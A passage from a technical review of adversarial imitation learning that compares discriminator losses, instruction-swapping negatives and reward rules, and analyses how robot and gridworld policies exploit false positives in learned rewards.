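$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D]+\max\Big\{-\beta,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)]\Big\}.$$

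The difference inside the braces estimates the loss on real failures. That loss cannot be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is a sign of overfitting. The constant β allows for chance variation between batches, though it was 0 in most of the experiments. When the difference falls below −β, the algorithm takes a step that increases it by raising the policy's scores and lowering the expert's.

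This step works against a discriminator that uses an irrelevant feature to tell expert states from policy states. If the discriminator gives every expert state 0.99 and every policy state 0.01, the difference at η = 0.5 is 0.01 − 2.30, or −2.29. Here the algorithm pushes against this near-perfect separation, which GAIL's usual loss favours.

The paper also gives a version of this loss in GAIL's notation, with the expert and policy averages swapped inside the maximum. That version does not follow from the derivation and is probably a misprint.

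### Lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil compared this method with GAIL on the three simulated tasks from their exploit examples, with five runs of each method. Both discriminators received only images, which the researchers randomly altered to discourage memorisation.

On the walking task, every method came close to the expert. On the lifting task, GAIL without altered images overfitted from the start, and the policy learned nothing. GAIL with altered images learned, but the positive-unlabelled version learned faster and ended close to the expert. On stacking, the hardest task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The positive-unlabelled version did much better, although it did not reach the best possible performance.

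Measurements of the discriminator in the lifting task help explain the gap. Xu and Denil kept some expert demonstrations and some failures out of training. GAIL's discriminator continued to accept the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted all the demonstrations, including the held-out ones. Despite its more lenient loss, it also rejected the held-out failures, as GAIL's discriminator did.

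In another test, the irrelevant blocks were cubes in the demonstrations but taller and narrower in the policy's environment, so the discriminator could have separated the two sources by block shape alone. The positive-unlabelled version again did better than GAIL.

Another experiment isolates the effect of the labels, using the second network that Xu and Denil added to their reward model to withhold reward in unfamiliar states. When they trained this network with all the policy's states as negative examples, performance on the lifting task improved at first and then gradually fell. When they treated those states as unlabelled, the policy did about as well as one trained with the true reward. On the stacking task, the policy trained with negative labels stopped improving and then got worse, while the one trained with unlabelled states converged to the best possible performance.

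Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated control tasks. They found that restrictions on the discriminator mattered only in the more complicated environments, which fits the lack of difference on the walking task. They also found that the best method depends on whether demonstrations come from people or from trained agents. Xu and Denil's demonstrations came from trained policies, so their improvement may differ in size with human demonstrations.

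### Choosing η

In the lifting task, Xu and Denil tested how η affects the discriminator once the policy has stopped improving. The discriminator classified nearly every trajectory as a failure when η was low and as a success when η was high. At η = 0.5, it classified both the held-out demonstrations and the held-out failures correctly, and the policy performed best.

A loss that assumes many successes produces this leniency even when the policy has none. Suppose the policy always fails, and the discriminator correctly scores its states 0.05 and the expert's 0.95. At η = 0.5, the corrected failure loss is 0.05 − 1.50 = −1.45. Because this estimate is negative, the algorithm raises the scores of the policy's failures.

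Xu and Denil also report that the discriminator accepted more of the policy's states as training went on, and that the share it accepted matched η when the policy converged. This is weak evidence that 0.5 was the true success rate. They explain that the loss encourages the discriminator to accept some proportion of the unlabelled states, so the loss partly produces this match. The network's tendencies determine which states it accepts, and those states could include exploits.

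The best values of η don't look like success rates either. Xu and Denil chose 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Every method nearly mastered walking, while the policy fell short on stacking, so actual success rates would run in the opposite order. They add that the best η depends on the number of demonstrations, which doesn't directly affect how often the policy succeeds. In practice, η seems to serve at least partly to set how strongly training discourages the discriminator from separating the two sources.

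### The same exploit under both methods

AGILE's ρ reflects a similar assumption to Xu and Denil's η, since a 25% failure rate means a 75% success rate. The two assumptions can be wrong in similar ways.

The early buffer contains 10% goal states, 30% exploit states and 60% ordinary failures. If the expert's states and the policy's goal states score 0.9, the exploit 0.7 and the ordinary failures 0.05, labelling every policy state as a failure gives an average loss of about 0.62. With the correct η of 0.1, the subtraction removes 0.23. The remaining 0.39 comes mostly from the exploit, and training lowers the exploit's score. With η = 0.5, the subtraction removes 1.15 and leaves −0.53, so the algorithm raises the policy's scores instead. This step most affects states whose scores are already high, so it raises the exploit's score more than those of the ordinary failures. In this example, the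 direction changes at an η of about 0.27.

Setting η too low causes the opposite problem later. If goal states make up 70% of the buffer and η is still 0.1, the subtraction compensates for only one seventh of them, and the discriminator trains on the rest as if they were failures.

Overestimating η does more damage when the discriminator ignores a word in the instruction. In the earlier example, it ignores the colour of the square, and 40% of the buffer shows the red circle above the wrong square. Learning the colour could reduce the basic loss by 0.84. With η = 0.5 and β = 0, however, the positive-unlabelled loss can fall to zero while the discriminator still ignores the colour, because the wrong-square states are counted within the half of the buffer assumed to be successes. Using the colour reduces the positive-unlabelled loss only when these states make up more than half of the buffer.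 If they make up 90%, the reduction could be 0.62.

Even with the correct success rate, the two methods rely on different assumptions. AGILE's filter works only if successes score higher than exploits; otherwise it removes the wrong states. Positive-unlabelled learning never ranks the policy's states, so scoring highest does not by itself exempt an exploit from the failure label. But its subtraction is accurate only if the policy's successes score like the demonstrations. In GridLU-Arrangements, where the dataset covers less than 0.3% of the goal states, many successes will not closely match any example. The filter can still spare one of these if the discriminator generalises well enough to score it highly.

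Neither paper compares the two methods on the same task. The evidence comes from one gridworld with language for the filter and from individual robot tasks without language for positive-unlabelled learning.

### A fixed guess about a changing success rate

Xu and Denil acknowledge that a fixed η is not strictly correct, because η should rise as the policy improves. They suggest a schedule or a running estimate but leave both to future work. They also suggest trying their approach on image generators.

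In *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) did the latter and also tested schedules. Their class prior is the assumed share of generated images good enough to count as real. They compared four settings on small pictures of cats and measured image quality throughout training.

| Class prior | Result |
|---|---|
| Rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7 | Better than the fast rise, and fairly stable later |
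| Starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 every 10,000 steps to 0.7 | Worst average quality |
| Fixed at 0.3 | More stable than either rising schedule, with competitive quality |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Worst at the start, best at the end, with large swings |

The poor start with a prior of 0.5 fits the theory. Guo and colleagues suggest that far fewer than half of the early images were good, so the assumption was wrong and made training unstable. But a rising prior did not give the best final results, even though image quality presumably improved during training. Both schedules ended at 0.7, so they may have risen too quickly or too far. Guo and colleagues set the schedules by hand and did not measure the share of good images, so the experiment does not test how well an accurate estimate would work. They also used the same random seed for every model, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due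 to chance.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) keeps η fixed at 0.5. A fixed value is easier to justify in that setting because the unlabelled data come from a stored dataset, whose share of successes does not change as the policy learns.

*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) combines the two approaches. A positive-unlabelled discriminator first picks out "safe" negative examples from a stored dataset, and a second discriminator then trains on the demonstrations and these negatives. The class prior is again chosen in advance, but the results were not sensitive to it. Sorting the data first resembles AGILE's filter, but here a separate discriminator provides the final scores. A stored dataset cannot fill up with new exploits of the discriminator, so this result is weak evidence about how sensitive adversarial training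 would be to the prior.

*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) studied a different source of wrong labels by mixing poor demonstrations with good ones on simulated walking and running tasks. Positive-unlabelled GAIL performed about as well as ordinary GAIL and sometimes worse. Correcting the policy's labels cannot help when the errors are in the positive examples, because the discriminator still learns to accept whatever the poor demonstrations show. A dataset with wrongly matched goal states would cause the same problem for an instruction-following agent. Wang and colleagues instead treat the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture, which improved on ordinary GAIL. Their method also needs a fixed mixing proportion, for which 0.7 usually worked best.

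None of these methods estimates the success rate during training from the policy's current behaviour. Using the share of the buffer that the discriminator accepts would count exploits as successes, giving an estimate of 40% instead of 10% in the early buffer. Setting ρ to 60% on that basis would discard only the goal states and the exploit. Setting η to 0.4 would make the corrected loss negative at the scores assumed above, so training would raise the exploit's score.

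A useful estimate therefore has to come from a judge other than the discriminator. If a person labelled 100 randomly chosen states from the early buffer, the estimated success rate would usually fall within about 6 percentage points of the true 10%. That is accurate enough to keep ρ between 60% and 90% in most cases, and η below 0.27. The person would have to label new samples as the policy improved, but not the whole buffer.

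## Making negative examples by swapping the instruction

If an agent follows many instructions, researchers can make negative examples without estimating its success rate. A trajectory that ends with a red circle above a blue square almost certainly fails "put a green triangle left of a red square", whatever the policy was trying to do. Żołna and colleagues therefore pair the trajectory with a different, randomly chosen instruction, a technique they call Fake Conditioning. The policy still acts on the original instruction, and only the discriminator receives the swapped one.

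### How often the new label is wrong

A swapped pair is mislabelled if the trajectory also satisfies the new instruction. The GridLU-Relations grammar from Bahdanau and colleagues can be used to estimate how often this happens. If a trajectory ends with a red circle above a blue square, each object can be described by colour, by shape, or by both, which gives nine combinations. Each combination has two wordings, since the circle is above the square and the square is below the circle, so the trajectory satisfies 18 instructions. One of these is the original, which leaves 17 of the other 989, or about 1.7%.

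This is a minimum, because an agent that has just dropped the circle is still in the circle's cell, so the grid also satisfies 12 instructions about the agent's position relative to the two blocks. That brings the total to 29, or 2.9%, and the third block may add more.

The error rate does not grow as the policy improves. If 1.7% of the negatives are really successes, a discriminator that can only tell success from failure should ideally give a success a score of 1/1.017, or 0.98. With GAIL's usual labels, the ideal score falls to 0.50 once the policy always succeeds.

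Instructions written in free-form language overlap in meaning more than instructions generated from a small grammar. Zhou and Small point out that "go to the kitchen and wash the dishes" and "clean the dishes on the dining table" can describe the same behaviour. Swapping one for the other would then label a successful example as a negative.

Swapping also needs more than one instruction. GoToRedBall has only one, so Żołna and colleagues trained on GoToLocal and then tested the agent on red balls. The agent succeeded 98.9% of the time with the smallest set of demonstrations, compared with 78.5% for GAIL trained on red balls alone.

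### What each set of negatives leaves out

Żołna and colleagues describe two ways of swapping and two auxiliary discriminators. Let 𝓑 be the policy's trajectories, 𝓔 the complete demonstrations, 𝓔′ the same demonstrations cut off before the end, *c̃* a swapped instruction and ∅ a fixed blank one. The loss on the negative examples is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{swapped agent trajectories:}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim\mathcal{B},\;\tilde c\neq c}\,[-\log(1-D(\tilde c,\tau))]\\
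\text{swapped expert trajectories:}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim\mathcal{E},\;\tilde c\neq c}\,[-\log(1-D(\tilde c,\tau))]\\
\text{Done Detector:}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim\mathcal{E}'}\,[-\log(1-D(c,\tau))]\\
\text{Blank Conditioning:}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim\mathcal{B}}\,[-\log(1-D(\varnothing,\tau))]
\end{aligned}$$

The positive examples are complete demonstrations in every case, with their original instructions or, for Blank Conditioning, the blank one.

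| Discriminator | Failures missing from its negative examples |
|---|---|
| Swapped agent trajectories | The policy's failures, paired with the instruction it was following |
| Swapped expert trajectories | Unfinished attempts, and anything the policy does but experts do not |
| Done Detector | A complete demonstration of the wrong task, and anything only the policy does |
| Blank Conditioning | Any mismatch between the behaviour and the instruction |

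If the policy always stops one cell short, leaving the circle two cells above the square, then with ordinary labels every final state in the buffer is a near miss for its own instruction. After the instructions on these agent trajectories are swapped, only about 1.7% are near misses for the instruction they come with, for the same reason that 1.7% of successes are mislabelled. Learning the adjacency rule could reduce the discriminator's loss by 1.39 with the ordinary labels, but by at most about 0.09 with the swapped ones. The policy could therefore collect reward for near misses for a long time.

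Swapping instructions trains the discriminator more strongly to use the words. A red circle correctly placed above a green square becomes a negative example when its instruction is replaced with "above a blue square". Swapping creates these pairs even if the policy never makes a mistake, whereas ordinary labelling creates them only once the policy starts putting the circle above the wrong square.

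With swapped expert trajectories, the ideal score is

$$D^*(c,\tau)=\frac{p(\tau\mid c)}{p(\tau\mid c)+\bar p(\tau)},$$

where *p*(*τ* | *c*) is how common the trajectory is among demonstrations of *c*, and *p̄*(*τ*) is how common it is among demonstrations of the other instructions. The policy does not appear in this formula. If no expert would produce a trajectory, its score is undefined, and it stays undefined however often the policy repeats it. The training is no longer adversarial.

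With swapped demonstrations, each one appears once as a positive, with its own instruction, and once as a negative, with another. Irrelevant features that reveal the source, such as a scratch on the robot's gripper, therefore don't help the discriminator predict the label. Swapping instructions on the agent's trajectories doesn't give this protection, because all the negatives still come from the policy. A discriminator that has already learned to match behaviour to instructions could reduce its loss by only about 0.09 by also using the scratch, but one that learns the scratch first can reduce its loss to zero without using the instruction.

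The Done Detector is meant to catch unfinished work. Its labels are correct as long as each demonstration ends as soon as the task is complete. Every complete demonstration ends with Done, the special action the agent uses to end an episode. If the shortened demonstrations lack this action, the detector could tell them apart by it alone, and would then accept any episode the policy ended with Done.

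Blank Conditioning rewards behaviour that looks like an expert's, regardless of the task. This is meant to keep the policy close to the trajectories on which a discriminator trained only on demonstrations is reliable, but it brings back the mislabelled successes.

Żołna and colleagues average the rewards from whichever discriminators they combine. A trajectory that exploits only one discriminator therefore still receives some reward, but less than a trajectory that all of them score highly.

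### Instructions that name a missing object

Swapping introduces its own shortcut. A random instruction often mentions something that is not in the scene, so the discriminator can reject the pair without evaluating what the agent did.

In a GridLU grid with a red circle, a blue square and a green triangle, 612 of the 989 possible swapped instructions, or 62%, name a block that isn't in the grid. A discriminator that checks only whether the named blocks are present would pass every positive example and the other 38% of the negatives, so the best score it could give a pair that passes is 1/1.38, or 0.72.

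In GridLU, the policy's instruction always names blocks that are present, so such a discriminator could score every state 0.72, including the starting grid. The policy would then get a false positive without exploring and have no reason to do anything. This is more likely than the problem Żołna and colleagues worry about, in which the agent gets a low reward whatever it does because its instruction names a missing object.

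In this example, the shortcut lowers the discriminator's loss from 1.39 to 0.81, and the discriminator can still remove the remaining 0.81 by learning where the blocks should go. If 95% of the swapped instructions named a missing object, only 0.20 would remain, and the starting grid would score 0.95. The problem therefore gets worse as the vocabulary grows relative to the number of objects in each scene.

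The Done Detector's positive and negative examples have the same instruction and the same scene, so a missing object cannot distinguish them.

### Trained on demonstrations alone

The table gives success rates on PutNextLocal, where the agent has to put one named object next to another.

| Discriminators | 1/64 of the demonstrations | 1/8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline GAIL | 26.9% | 80.8% | 94.9% |
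| Swapped agent | 91.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Swapped agent + Done Detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Swapped agent + Blank Conditioning | 59.4% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Swapped expert | 91.0% | 97.9% | 53.1% |
| Swapped expert + Done Detector | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Swapped expert + Blank Conditioning | 37.6% | 83.3% | 78.5% |

With all the demonstrations, the discriminator trained only on swapped expert trajectories produced a policy that succeeded 53.1% of the time, far below baseline GAIL. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the agent exploited the discriminator. Either of two changes alone fixed the problem. Success rose to 99.1% when the negatives came from the policy's trajectories, and to 99.6% when the Done Detector was added.

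The comparison is good in several respects. The task, demonstrations and network design stayed the same, and only the negative examples and the added reward changed. The two remedies also fit the suspicion, because demonstrations with swapped instructions are all complete, so nothing in them teaches the discriminator to reject a policy that picks up the green ball and declares itself done before reaching the red key. The Done Detector supplies those missing negatives. They contain none of the policy's own behaviour, so the detector's success suggests that the accepted failures looked like unfinished demonstrations rather than something no expert would do.

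The direction of the effect is harder to explain, because more demonstrations should leave fewer gaps to exploit. Yet the same discriminator gave 97.9% with an eighth of the demonstrations and 91.0% with a sixty-fourth. Each figure is an average of three runs, but one bad run cannot account for the drop to 53.1%, since at least two runs must have finished below 80% to produce that average.

The success rate could also be low because the discriminator rejected too many genuine successes, or because it used the missing-object shortcut and rewarded everything alike. Żołna and colleagues neither describe the failed episodes nor report their scores. Modelled reward that kept rising while success fell would have been much stronger evidence.

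Results on PickupLoc were more mixed. With all the demonstrations, swapped expert trajectories gave 94.6%, again below baseline GAIL's 98.2%. Adding the Done Detector raised this only to 96.7%, while swapped agent trajectories reached 99.5% without the detector. If exploitation was the cause here too, at least some of the exploits were not unfinished demonstrations, and correcting them required examples of the policy's own behavior.

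Training stopped once the agent had succeeded more than 99% of the time in ten evaluations, or after 48 hours if it never did. The agent therefore had less time to find an exploit in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones. The 99.6% result shows that the combination can train a good policy, but not that its reward would have stayed reliable with more training.

Exploitation is the most plausible explanation of the 53.1%, but the evidence for it is indirect. The practical advice is better supported. Adding the Done Detector to either kind of swapping improved or roughly maintained success on all three levels. Blank Conditioning sometimes helped and sometimes did serious damage, especially with few demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues attribute the damage to mislabelled successes.

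### The playroom discriminator

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's paper on playroom agents, uses swapped instructions only to help train the part of its GAIL discriminator that combines images with words. The reward still comes from that discriminator, which treats the policy's behaviour as negative under the instruction the policy was given.

A small classifier attached to this part learns to predict whether an image and an instruction come from the same episode. To make mismatched pairs, the researchers shift the instructions by one place within the training batch, so each image gets the next episode's instruction. They use only human episodes for this language-matching loss, and multiply the GAIL loss by 0.01 so that language matching dominates. The classifier's output is never used as reward, so the policy would not directly earn reward by fooling it.

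The discriminator judges a single moment at a time. An image from before the person has touched anything counts as a match if it is paired with the right instruction. The loss can therefore train the discriminator to associate "lift a red robot" with a red object in the centre of the view, but it doesn't directly train it to recognise whether the robot left the floor.

The colour test on this discriminator, in which changing "white robot" to "red robot" lowered the reward, is also limited because there was no red robot in the room. The reward may have fallen because the discriminator recognised that the solver was holding the wrong robot, or only because nothing in view matched the words. The language-matching loss trains the discriminator to detect the second kind of mismatch, since instructions from other rooms often name objects that the current room lacks. Naming a different object that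 was also in view would have been a harder test.

The ablations do not isolate the effect of the swapped instructions either. In human ratings, agents that only copied human actions succeeded 20% of the time. Adding the auxiliary losses raised this to 37%, adding GAIL raised it to 47%, and replaying human instruction-givers during training raised it to 57%. But the first step added language matching to the policy along with another loss about which objects are in view, and the second added the whole discriminator. A simpler test, putting a named object on the bed, included an agent with GAIL but without the auxiliary losses. That agent did reasonably well, and adding the losses gave the best result. But adding them changed both the policy and the discriminator, and the changes to the discriminator included random image alterations.

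The researchers built a separate model to judge episodes rather than provide reward, and it gives a cleaner comparison. They trained it on human judgments of human episodes and created extra negative examples by swapping the instructions on successful ones. The swaps improved the model's validation score by 3.38%, and the researchers call them crucial for the best performance.

Even with swapped instructions as negatives, the same model was poor at judging the best agent's episodes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 62% on these episodes, compared with 82% on human ones and 50% for guessing. Its predicted success rates were still close to the true ones across many agents. If that also held for the best agent, the model must have accepted roughly four in ten of that agent's failures. No policy had trained against this model, so these were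 ordinary false positives, but a policy rewarded by it would have had many such errors to exploit.

### Writing an instruction to fit the behaviour

Zhou and Small swap in a correct instruction to make positive examples, rather than a wrong one to make negative examples. A network trained on the demonstrations generates an instruction that describes each trajectory. If the policy was told to go to the kitchen but ended up in the hall, the network might generate "walk to the hall", and the trajectory paired with that instruction becomes a positive example. The same trajectory paired with the original instruction remains a negative example.

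Because the policy's trajectories now appear among both the positive and negative examples, features that merely identify the policy help the discriminator less. However, a badly written instruction can put a failure among the positives, which trains the discriminator to accept it.

Zhou and Small used the generated instructions in three ways and tested each use separately on navigation through photographed buildings. The success rates are for buildings that also appeared in training.

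| Use of generated instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 44.9% |
| Extra descriptions of the demonstrations | 45.0% |
| Positive examples from the policy's trajectories | 42.7% |
| Both of the above | 50.4% |
| Both, and new instructions for the policy to follow | 53.0% |

The drop to 42.7% occurred because generated instructions appeared only among the positive examples in this version. Zhou and Small observed that the discriminator learned to recognise these instructions and gave them high rewards "regardless of what action is taken". This is a documented false positive in a discriminator that both follows language and learns alongside the policy. The policy could not exploit it, because it cannot choose its instruction and received only human-written ones in this version. The false positive did harm because half of the positive examples taught the discriminator about writing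 style instead of navigation.

Adding generated descriptions of the demonstrations solved this. The policy then also received generated instructions, and its attempts at them became negatives, so the style of an instruction no longer predicted the label. Swapping causes a similar problem when the new instruction names an object that isn't in the scene, because the discriminator can then predict the label without looking at what the agent did.

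### Mismatched instructions in recent reward models

Several robot reward models from 2025 and 2026 use the same method, though none of those below is trained alongside the policy. *ReWiND* (2025) predicts how far a robot has progressed through a task. Its training target is 0.5 halfway through a video that matches the instruction and 0 throughout an unrelated video. The researchers warn that training on these targets with a small set of demonstrations is unlikely to be enough for unseen tasks, and that the rewards must also suit the policy's own attempts.

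*RoboReward* comes closest to combining swapped expert trajectories with the Done Detector. Its training data include successful recordings paired with new instructions, under which they count as failures or near misses, and successful recordings cut short to show partial progress. The two procedures produced 54,135 examples, including those held back for testing.

Such negatives may not be necessary. *Dream2Reward* (2026) trains only on successful demonstrations and uses mismatched instructions as a test. Successful recordings received lower rewards when paired with the wrong instruction, and failed episodes also received lower rewards than successful ones. But these are differences between groups, so individual failures could still score high, and training a policy on the reward would reinforce them.

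Negative examples made by swapping the instruction also don't cover every kind of failure, because changing the instruction on a careful demonstration cannot make the execution clumsy. *Position* (2026) argues that robot reward models need examples of real bad behaviour, and tests this by showing such examples to an existing model before it scores new recordings. The gains were largest for examples with detailed reward labels, particularly where the fault was clumsy or unsafe execution.

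*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what a policy does with such a model. It used frozen reward models to train simulated robot policies to open the middle drawer, and counted how often the robot opened the upper drawer instead. The starting policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of episodes and the wrong one in 14.1%.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
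|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned reward model | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| The 8-billion-parameter *RoboReward* model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

These policies learned to act on the wrong object because the reward model rewarded it. This error remains undocumented for co-trained discriminators. *RoboReward*'s relabelled negatives did not prevent it. On the starting policy's episodes, the model gave wrong-drawer failures an average reward of 0.95, the same as successes. The average across all of these episodes was 0.79.

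Robometer had learned to recognize a drawer being opened but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction, and its overall accuracy hid this. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures made little progress and were easy to reject. Against failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot opened the middle one.

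They recommend training on negatives that show the same action applied to another object in the scene. For swapped instructions, that means drawing the replacement only from those that fit the scene. In the GridLU grid with three different blocks, this would leave 377 of the 989 instructions. The 17 that the red circle and blue square also satisfy would then make up 4.5% of the swaps instead of 1.7%. An ideal discriminator would still score a success at about 0.96, and it could no longer reject a pair just because a block was missing.

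## Turning the discriminator's score into reward

The rule that turns the discriminator's score into reward determines how much reward the policy gets for an error. AGILE gives the same reward for a red circle two cells above the blue square, scored at 0.7, as for the correct arrangement, scored at 0.99. GAIL's rule would give the correct arrangement almost four times as much reward as the error, and another common rule would give both a negative reward.

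### Five reward rules

AGILE gives a reward of 1 when the discriminator's score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. GAIL's rule is easy to get wrong because Ho and Ermon treat log *D* as a cost that the policy minimises, where *D* is high for the policy's behaviour. If *D* is instead high for the expert's behaviour and the policy maximises a reward, the rule becomes −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative.

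Bahdanau and colleagues initially took GAIL's reward to be log *D*, which is never positive, and an earlier version of their paper argued that the threshold was better. An appendix to the later version corrects the formula to −log(1 − *D*), although the main text still describes GAIL's reward as a log-probability. They expect that AGILE would work with −log(1 − *D*) but never tested it, so their experiments don't show whether the threshold is better than GAIL's actual reward.

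Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL, uses the sum of the two formulas, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), as the reward. This sum is the log-odds, which is positive when the score *D* is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

A fifth rule came from an automated search. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model combine and modify existing formulas, and tested 200 candidates on a simple video game. In terms of *D*, the best one is

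$$\frac{D^3}{D^2+(1-D)^2}.$$

The reward rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The resulting method is called DAIL. The table gives the reward per step under each rule, using natural logarithms.

| Rule | Score 0.05 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (AGILE) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| log *D* | −3.00 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.01 |
| −log(1 − *D*) (GAIL) | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 4.61 |
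| Log-odds (AIRL) | −2.94 | −0.41 | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| DAIL | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

The threshold rewards a near miss the most, but it gives nothing once further training lowers the score to 0.5. GAIL's reward only shrinks as the score falls, so an exploit that the discriminator has pushed down from 0.7 to 0.4 still earns 0.51 per step. That can be enough to keep the policy using the exploit if it has found nothing better.

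At high scores, the threshold has the advantage. GAIL's reward has no upper limit, so a false positive scored at 0.999 earns 6.91, 50% more than a genuine success scored at 0.99. With a threshold, the discriminator's overconfidence earns the policy nothing extra. Implementations of GAIL usually cap the reward, as Żołna and colleagues do by adding a small constant inside the logarithm, but this limits the error without removing it.

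Chirra and colleagues found that most of the state-action pairs their policies visited had log-odds between −1 and 0, equivalent to scores between 0.27 and 0.5. They associated scores near 0.12 with almost random behaviour. GAIL's reward for such behaviour is about 0.13, or 18% of its reward at a score of 0.5, while DAIL's is less than 1% of its own reward at 0.5. They suggest that GAIL's relatively large reward for this behaviour makes its training noisier. On the game used for the search, DAIL's return was 12.5% higher than GAIL's, though it outperformed GAIL with only three of five ways of regularising the discriminator.

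AGILE's threshold would also give no reward for the random behaviour, but it would give none for most of the better attempts either. These experiments used single tasks without language and measured how well the policy imitated an expert, so they do not show which rule produces the fewest exploits.

### Paying at every step

The timing of the reward can matter more than its size. Suppose the policy can put the circle two cells above the square by step 3, while the correct arrangement takes until step 15. It then leaves the blocks alone until the episode ends at step 30. With AGILE's threshold and its discount factor of 0.99, the lookalike returns

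$$\sum_{t=3}^{30}0.99^{\,t-1}=\frac{0.99^{2}-0.99^{30}}{0.01}\approx 24.0,$$

and the goal returns

$$\sum_{t=15}^{30}0.99^{\,t-1}=\frac{0.99^{14}-0.99^{30}}{0.01}\approx 12.9.$$

Training therefore favors the lookalike, even if the policy can reach the goal and the discriminator scores the goal perfectly. The difference in return grows when the goal takes longer to reach. Episodes in GridLU-Arrangements last 45 steps, so finishing a shape at step 30 would return 11.1, while holding a false positive from step 3 would return 34.4.

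Other rules change the comparison. The next table assumes scores of 0.05 on the way, 0.7 for the lookalike and 0.99 for the goal.

| Rule | Lookalike from step 3 | Goal from step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 24.0 | 12.9 |
| log *D* | −14.5 | −39.4 |
| −log(1 − *D*) | 29.0 | 60.1 |
| Log-odds | 14.5 | 20.7 |
| DAIL | 14.2 | 12.8 |

GAIL's reward and the log-odds favour the goal because they give much more reward for a higher score. Under log *D*, each step on the way carries a penalty of 3.00, so the policy stops at the first state that reduces the penalty. DAIL slightly favours the lookalike, much as the threshold does.

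These results depend on the discriminator scoring the goal well above the lookalike. If mislabelled successes lower the goal's score to 0.5, its return under GAIL's rule falls from 60.1 to 9.6, far below the lookalike's.

Giving the reward once, at the end of the episode, nearly removes the benefit of arriving early. If every episode lasts 30 steps, the lookalike and the goal receive the same thresholded reward. If the episode ends as soon as the agent finishes, the lookalike returns 0.98 and the goal 0.87, so the lookalike's advantage is 13% instead of 86%. However, the lookalike still receives as much reward as the goal, and the policy may well find it first.

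Reward at every step makes the exploit attractive, but it would also help the discriminator correct it sooner. An agent that holds the lookalike from step 3 fills 28 of the episode's 30 places in the buffer with examples of it. If every episode went this way, AGILE's filter at ρ = 25% could not discard all these examples, and they would make up about 73% of the discriminator's negatives.

### Survival bias

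AGILE's episodes have a fixed length, but in many environments an episode can end early, for example when a robot falls over or an agent reaches its goal. The agent then receives no more reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that the sign of the reward can therefore influence the policy by itself. A reward that is always positive encourages the policy to prolong the episode, which is known as survival bias, while one that is always negative encourages it to end the episode, whether or not it has done the task.

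Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A looping policy moves from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. The ideal discriminator compares how often each makes each move:

| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of looping policy's moves | Ideal score | GAIL reward |
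|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| State 2 to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the loop returns 2.44. The discriminator scores every move correctly, including the backward move, which gets 0. The loop returns more because it repeats a move that the expert makes. A policy that never finishes may therefore be collecting reward without exploiting any false positives.

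Kostrikov and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the discriminator with a constant score of 0.5. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the policy still reached a true reward of around 1,000. That was about a third of the expert's reward and more than behavioural cloning achieved. The constant reward contained no information about hopping, but the policy collected more of it by staying upright. On two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, GAIL's reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

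In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested several rules on five gridworld tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode before the time limit. In the other three, a failure can also end it early. GoToDoor has four doors and ends when the agent opens any of them, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, even if the agent has skipped the red one, and DistShift ends if the agent touches lava.

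| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − *D*) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log *D* | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log *D*, with *D* fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Log-odds | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With GAIL's reward, episodes always ran to the time limit. With a constant penalty, the agent in GoToDoor went to the nearest door to end the episode. This would look like a discriminator error on the word "red", but no discriminator was involved. Wrong-object failures are therefore weak evidence of a false positive unless the reward rule encourages neither shorter nor longer episodes.

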